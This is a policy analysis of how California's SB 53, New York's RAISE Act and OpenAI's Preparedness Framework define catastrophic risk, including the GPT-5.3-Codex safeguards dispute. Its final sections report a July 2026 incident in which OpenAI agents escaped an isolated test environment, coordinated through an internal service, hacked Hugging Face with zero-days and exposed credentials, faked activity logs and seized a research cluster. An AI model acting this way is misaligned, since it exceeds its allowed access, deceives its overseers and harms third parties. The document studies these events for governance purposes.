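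A company might also promise more than the law requires, for example by setting a threshold for attacks like the one on the ports. It is unclear whether that promise would bind the company. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing *catastrophic risks*, so the company could argue that its promise about human-directed attacks was never legally part of the framework.

The whistleblower rules in the Labor Code use the same definition but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", a broader term with no minimum amount of computing power. The rules therefore also cover a frontier developer's employees when they disclose dangers in its smaller models, although the developer does not have to report incidents involving those models.

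The protection is narrow in other respects. It covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so a sales engineer who notices a danger must rely on older, more general laws. The Labor Code's definition of "critical safety incident" includes thefts of model weights that damage only property, which may extend the protection to a few more security staff. Unless the employee is reporting a violation of the main act, she must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The risk of a $2 billion theft by a model acting alone would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but it probably does not endanger anyone's health or safety. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups complained that such terms are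 inherently subjective.

The term "catastrophic risk" also limits local governments, because SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage that risk. A narrow definition leaves cities more room to regulate, so a city could argue that its own rule on human-directed cyberattacks is still valid.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

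SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. A final category covered other grave harms of comparable severity. This category addressed the problem of open texture because it could cover harms the drafters had not imagined, but it left developers less sure what they had to prevent.

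New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act, which also defined "critical harm", in June 2025, while California's new bill was going through several drafts. The port attack shows how much those drafts differed.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property loss | Cyberattacks covered | Port attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | On critical infrastructure, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Covered |
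| Original RAISE Act (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Probably not covered |
| SB 53 draft (July 2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Any that a model can "conduct or assist in" | Covered |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Those with no meaningful human oversight | Probably not covered |
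| Amended RAISE Act (March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Probably not covered |

Between July and September 2025, California's legislators halved the number of victims the definition requires, which widened it, and removed the words "assist in", which narrowed it. The September analysis gives no reason for the lower number, but it says legislators narrowed definitions "to address opposition concerns". They also weakened the bill by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

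Another of these changes is harder to reconcile with the law's purpose. The July draft counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The enacted law requires the developer to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The committee writes that incident reporting should help people deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone seems an ideal case for such a report. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

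New York then replaced its own definition with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The two texts differ only in small details, such as New York's writing "fifty" as a word.

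In the text of the amending bill, S8828, published by the New York State Senate (2026), the third kind of conduct is only "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds the words "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Those words would make the definition circular, because a reader would need to know what a catastrophic risk was to decide whether an escape posed one. They come from the bill's definition of a critical safety incident, where they apply to models that deceive their developers. They are not circular there, because the bill defines catastrophic risk separately.

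The two states require slightly different frameworks, though Morrison Foerster also calls these identical. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A vague framework should therefore be easier to challenge in New York.

New York's amendment widened the definition to cover disasters with half as many victims, but it changed developers' duties more. It repealed the original act's ban on large developers deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

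### Which changes were arguments about a word?

In a metalinguistic negotiation, people argue about a word by using it, as the radio callers did with "athlete". Most of the drafting changes are not like this, because legislators who strike out "assist in" are discussing the wording openly. The legislators also did not need to disagree about what a catastrophe is. A company can want human-directed attacks left out of a reporting law simply because it wants to file fewer reports.

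SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in the duties it imposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed SB 1047 put more weight on transparency and less on liability. In his veto message, Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole act with California's text or veto it, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise. Each side had its own definition and could read the other's, but they were negotiating the whole statute, not just the definition.

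In SB 53, the legislature used "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the findings and in its defined sense in the rules. The findings warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Under the act's definition, however, only a "frontier model" can pose such a risk, and a frontier model must be trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A model behind the frontier may therefore be unable to pose any catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

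The trade groups also used "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. They argued in a letter that the bill would not "fully address concerns about powerful models capable of catastrophic risk", because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, could build such models. The legislature's finding shows that it largely agreed about the danger, so more facts about DeepSeek would not have ended the argument. The two sides still disagreed about which models the law should treat as posing a catastrophic risk, and the trade groups argued their side by using the phrase in a sense that the bill did not. They probably cared more about their members' costs than about what the phrase meant, but that is common in metalinguistic negotiations.

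### The same words in three states

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) treats the three laws as a group and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

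Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois sponsor, described a more ambitious aim. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she said that the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The borrowed definition suits that aim less well, because whether a criminal was supervising the model matters little to someone who wants to prevent a $1.4 billion attack on a port.

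Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, much like the requirement that California had dropped. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking a developer's compliance will have to judge what counts as a catastrophic risk in unclear cases, and may disagree with the developer.

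In California the developer is the first to decide whether the definition applies, when it chooses whether to file a report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but only the Attorney General can sue, and a judge would make the final decision. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

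New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, and those rules could probably define "single incident." If the office decided that 10,000 small thefts by one model were one incident, a developer would have to report them in New York within 72 hours, but could still tell California, under the same definition, that it had nothing to report.

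## OpenAI's "severe harm" and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI wrote a definition of catastrophe almost two years before California enacted one. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised in a beta version of its Preparedness Framework to track "catastrophic risks", which it defined as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. The definition expressly included threats to humanity's survival.

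The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaces the earlier term with "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial threshold is unchanged, but "many" people has become "thousands", so 300 deaths could have met the first definition but cannot meet the second. The new term also covers only the amount of harm, and other parts of the framework address likelihood.

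OpenAI explains the high bar in a footnote. It wants the worst risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. That is a good reason to use a high bar when choosing what a limited number of specialists should work on, but OpenAI also uses its definition of severe harm to decide when safeguards are good enough. It may release a dangerous model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so safeguards that would stop an attack on a whole city but not one that killed 200 people could pass.

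### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the amount in the definition.
4. Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
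5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three capabilities qualify: help with biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others go on a second list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without full thresholds. One of these is *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI put it there because it thought its account of the danger was not yet mature enough, a decision that became important in 2026.

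The beta had also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't explain which criterion they failed. They seem most likely to have failed the fifth. A campaign that slowly turned parents against vaccines might kill thousands of children, but it would take years, giving health officials time to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed to the beta's highest threshold for persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm quickly.

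### High and Critical

Each tracked capability has two thresholds. A model at the *High* level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the *Critical* level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process itself when connected to equipment |
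| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

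OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

None of these thresholds is written in terms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. OpenAI's staff link the thresholds to severe harm by judging which capabilities would meaningfully increase the risk of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

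### A second document with different numbers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework SB 53 requires OpenAI to have, and it also serves as a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice.

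In it, OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". OpenAI also acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

OpenAI's thresholds are much higher than California's. "Thousands" of people presumably means at least 2,000, which is 40 times California's threshold, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars presumably means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's. In effect, California's definition equates one victim with $20 million of damage, while OpenAI's equates one victim with $100 million. OpenAI doesn't explain this ratio, and may never have intended its two figures to imply one.

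OpenAI's definition is also broader in some respects, because it counts all economic damage and the harm need not come from a single incident. If a model shut down a country's payment system for a month, the economy might lose $300 billion with hardly any damage to property. This would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would not be a catastrophe under California's if lost business does not count as lost property.

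OpenAI also uses the term "severe harm" in the new document. It does not define the term there, but 51 deaths evidently qualify. An employee who applied the Preparedness Framework's definition would set the threshold about 40 times too high.

The new document also refers only to "fatalities", while California counts serious injuries as well. A chlorine attack that killed 12 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's sentence. Other wording in the document mostly makes up for this omission. The figures follow the word "including", so they are only examples. More importantly, OpenAI states that its "systemic" risks cover catastrophic risks under California's act, so the statutory definition applies, including its coverage of injuries. Staff must also compare any incident with the reporting criteria in the law itself. The omission therefore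 probably changes no legal duty, although anyone who relied on that sentence alone would misunderstand the law.

In other places OpenAI went further than California because it was also writing for the EU. It brought back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation", although it calls its approach exploratory. Its cyberattack section covers models that make attacks much easier for malicious people, whether or not a person supervises the model. That would include the $1.4 billion attack on the ports, which California's definition probably leaves out.

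### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had not yet published this second document when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The model had reached the required scores on three sets of tests, which covered hacking puzzles, vulnerabilities in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. On the simulated networks it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considers good results on all three sets necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so it concluded only that it could not rule High out. Fortune (2026) quotes a less careful post on X, in which chief executive Sam Altman called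 it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The difference in wording did not affect OpenAI's duties, because the company accepted that treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards.

OpenAI then described its safeguards against criminals who might misuse the model. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and limited some users' access. The dispute was about a different danger, that the model might act against OpenAI's intentions while the company's own staff were using it. Researchers call this *misalignment*. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework has this line:

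> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment"

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. It then noted that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and it promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework.

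Five days later, Beatrice Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the law, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

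OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

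### Testing the two readings

The disputed line comes from a table in which each row gives a capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row's risk column, where OpenAI explains that if a model has long-range autonomy and can also get around monitoring or escape an isolated test environment, the company could lose its ability to track every other risk.

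OpenAI's reading relies on the purpose of the rule. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways harm could occur. The only risk in this row that involves a misaligned model also involves long-range autonomy, so the safeguards would have nothing to prevent in a model without that autonomy. On this view, the rule's wording covers GPT-5.3-Codex but its purpose does not, as in Fuller's example of an army truck mounted on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles.

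The Midas Project bases its reading on the wording of the line, which contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI could have added a second condition, as it did in the neighbouring column.

The appendix cited in the disputed line is evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI could support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to *meet* the requirement. But on OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy, and none of those could use this claim. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, which weakens this argument a little, but the claim's inclusion is still hard to explain if OpenAI's reading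 is right.

The entry for long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories, is also relevant. There, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. If this entry already covers autonomous models, then on OpenAI's reading the line about cybersecurity would mostly repeat it. The cybersecurity line adds more if it also covers models whose autonomy nobody has established. This evidence is weaker, since companies often repeat themselves in policies.

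At least one outside reader had interpreted the line as the Midas Project did, ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex was released. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, though he was not certain of the details.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it requires moving a condition from one column to another and leaves part of the appendix with no purpose.

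A lack of autonomy helps OpenAI on either reading, so the practical difference is mainly who has to prove what. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy, or that other safeguards were adequate, before using it widely inside the company. On OpenAI's reading, it could go ahead until evidence of autonomy appeared. In February 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, so it would have struggled to prove that the model had or lacked autonomy.

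### Meaning, facts or a better rule?

One factual question in the dispute was whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the evidence in OpenAI's safety report was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when Irregular, a security lab, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, the model solved none of the challenges.

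OpenAI's factual claims were also hard to reconcile. A model can qualify as High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that did this would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI took precautions because it said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in this way, but on autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards.

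Even if better tests had shown that the model lacked autonomy, the Midas Project could have maintained that OpenAI had to produce a Safeguards Report saying so. The complaint would have been much less serious, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what the sentence required.

The dispute was still mainly about how to interpret an existing text, which both sides could consult, and OpenAI's interpretation was the weaker one. It was not a metalinguistic negotiation, because neither side was using "High" or "misalignment" in a new sense in order to recommend that sense.

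OpenAI's note also promised to write the autonomy condition into later versions of the policy. That rule has some merit, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme, and strict safeguards slow down the people who work with it. But the rule needs a reliable test for autonomy. Without one, the duty might begin only after a model had shown its autonomy in some other way, possibly by causing an incident.

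OpenAI could have adopted this rule openly, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. Instead, OpenAI presented the condition as what the sentence had always meant, which let it avoid saying that it had changed a commitment or failed to keep one. Calvin made a similar complaint. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies.

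The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In practice, OpenAI released the model under its own interpretation.

### What has changed since

The Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the disputed line. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI now names this document as its framework under SB 53, so a critic making the same complaint about a newer model would have much looser wording to rely on.

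The Preparedness Framework has apparently not changed. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, the company had evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical using the 2025 threshold, and the company released Astra two days later. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. The clarification OpenAI promised in February still appears only as a note in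 the safety report for an older model.

OpenAI's practice has moved closer to what its critics wanted. After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to require close monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places Sol at the High level, so the monitoring requirement starts at High. It does not depend on a finding of long-range autonomy.

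## The July 2026 OpenAI hacking incident

In July 2026, copies of several OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and the attack physically harmed no one. Critics thought one of the models had crossed the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They also asked why California's new law had not required OpenAI to report the attack.

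### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles, to test how well its models could hack. In each puzzle, an *agent* (a copy of a model that carries out a task with software tools) has to break into a program set up for the test. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in released products. It relied on a closed test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

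OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how that environment failed. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, then reached the internet through it. Some looked for the answers to their puzzles and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They used previously unknown software flaws, and login details that people had left exposed online, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. An internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

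The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents already had the right answers, but they had read online that the scoring would also check how they got them. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) summarises Hugging Face's investigation, which dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents were also fairly cautious, asking only for a simulation whenever they sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud service.

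Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. According to The Record, it reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". However, in a timeline published in August, OpenAI dated the security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

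In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

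### Did a model reach the Critical level?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding and building working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is planning and carrying out a whole attack on "hardened targets" using "novel strategies", given "only a high level desired goal".

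*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three critics on whether the attack met this definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a "plain reading" led to the same conclusion, because the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

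OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company would publish a technical report after a thorough review.

The words "without human intervention" are the easiest to apply. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its staff did intervene in early July by closing off one of the agents' routes, but that hindered the attack. OpenAI also can't use the missing safeguards to argue that the threshold wasn't met, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not something normally stops it.

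The critics have a harder time showing that the incident meets the "many" requirement. The agents broke through the defences of two organisations, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is not many. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services, and entered a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured, but none of these was much of a test of their hacking ability. The critics could reply that a model able to break into two well-defended companies in a week could probably break into more, which is plausible but would need further evidence.

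OpenAI does not define "hardened", but its High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably requires stronger defences. Hugging Face had a security team good enough to catch the attack, but the agents got in partly with login details that anyone could have found. OpenAI's research systems fit the term better. The company had described the test environment as "highly isolated", and the framework lists OpenAI's infrastructure alongside military and industrial systems as possible targets of a Critical model. If OpenAI denied that its systems were hardened, it would be saying that it tested dangerous models in a poorly defended environment.

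Johnston himself raised a doubt about "all severity levels". He thought OpenAI might require a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. OpenAI later reported that the agents gained full control of one Hugging Face server, but that does not show they could find every class of flaw.

The critics have a better argument under the second route to Critical, because it does not require "many" systems or every level of severity. OpenAI gives attacks involving "novel zero-days" as an example of a novel operation, and the agents used several such zero-days. They also had less guidance than the definition allows, because their assigned goal was to solve a puzzle and they chose the target themselves. The main remaining doubt is whether the targets were hardened enough.

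The definition describes what "a model" can do, but hundreds of agents carried out this attack together, which OpenAI probably did not foresee in 2025. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, the agents achieved much more than any one of them might have alone. A test of a single agent could have found no Critical capability. This is an example of open texture, since the wording does not settle whether the abilities of 700 cooperating copies belong to the model. It seems reasonable to count them, because anyone who can run one copy can usually run many.

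None of this proves that the internal model was Critical, but OpenAI did not require proof when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and Astra as possibly Critical. It did so because it could not rule those levels out. OpenAI had promised to review the July incident under the framework, but it did not rate the internal model in its summary of 26 August or in its announcement about Astra, a later model that was not involved in the attack.

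### What a Critical finding would have required

A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop developing the model until it had specified suitable safeguards. A company can specify a safeguard without building it, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development.

A Critical finding would have changed little for the internal model after the attack, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted it and stopped researchers from using it. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But OpenAI took these measures voluntarily and could decide when to end them. A Critical finding for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more disruptive, because the public was already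 using that model.

The attack also exposed a problem with the timing of OpenAI's safeguards. The framework's strictest safeguards depend on a model's rating, but OpenAI has to test the model to rate it, and this attack began during such a test. Better wording for the Critical threshold would not have prevented that. OpenAI needed strong safeguards during the test, before it knew the model's rating.

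Even a clear breach of the Critical rule might not have broken California law, because OpenAI now names a different document as its framework under SB 53.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Here is how the July attack compares with each.

| Kind of incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injury |
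| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, as California defines it | No deaths or injuries, and no sign of $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

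KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded within days that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

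The agents' conduct is the kind that California's definition of catastrophic risk covers, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Either would have met the definition if the damage had been large enough. The hypothetical $1.4 billion attack on the ports does enough damage, but a criminal supervises the model. The law therefore probably doesn't require a report of either attack.

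KQED is right about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth requires no injury or damage. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If the agents did this to hide their actions from OpenAI, it would probably count as using deception to subvert monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations is also narrower than KQED suggests. It appears only in the fourth kind, and it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into the programs it is given, and OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would fake their logs.

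It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, and hundreds of agents that can hide their work while breaking into companies seem much more likely to cause a billion dollars of damage than agents that cannot. But these agents were looking for puzzle answers, and they simulated their destructive commands. There is a reasonable argument for a duty to report under the fourth kind, but a court could rule either way. Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their findings, so the public did not yet know about the logs.

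### Wiener, Newsom and OpenAI respond

In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that the governor had been wrong to veto SB 1047 and that it would have covered this incident.

He is probably right about the incident. SB 1047 defined a reportable safety incident separately from "critical harm", as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers would have had 72 hours to report one. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have argued that the incident was exempt because nobody was injured.

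The governor's office replied that Newsom had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated". Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack.

In August, OpenAI also proposed strengthening California's SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

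The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring a count of deaths or dollars. It would not cover the days after 13 July, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster, because OpenAI is not a third party. That seems a serious omission, since a model that controls its developer's systems may be able to disable the monitoring that other safeguards depend on. The proposal also sets a low bar for outside targets, which an agent would meet by using an exposed password to read one private file.

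LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Newsom's September executive order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to advise on how the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down. It also directed agencies to speed up two recently signed laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors.

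The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include state baseline standards, emergency shutdown powers, broader incident reporting, and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The Governor of California's announcement explained no other new term and did not redefine "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". Lawmakers would still have to decide what the broader reporting should cover.

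### Should the law wait for deaths and dollars?

According to the findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), incident reports should help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The July attack was one of the most informative events for that purpose since the law took effect, because it showed that models could break into a real company without direction, and officials could learn this while the damage was still small.

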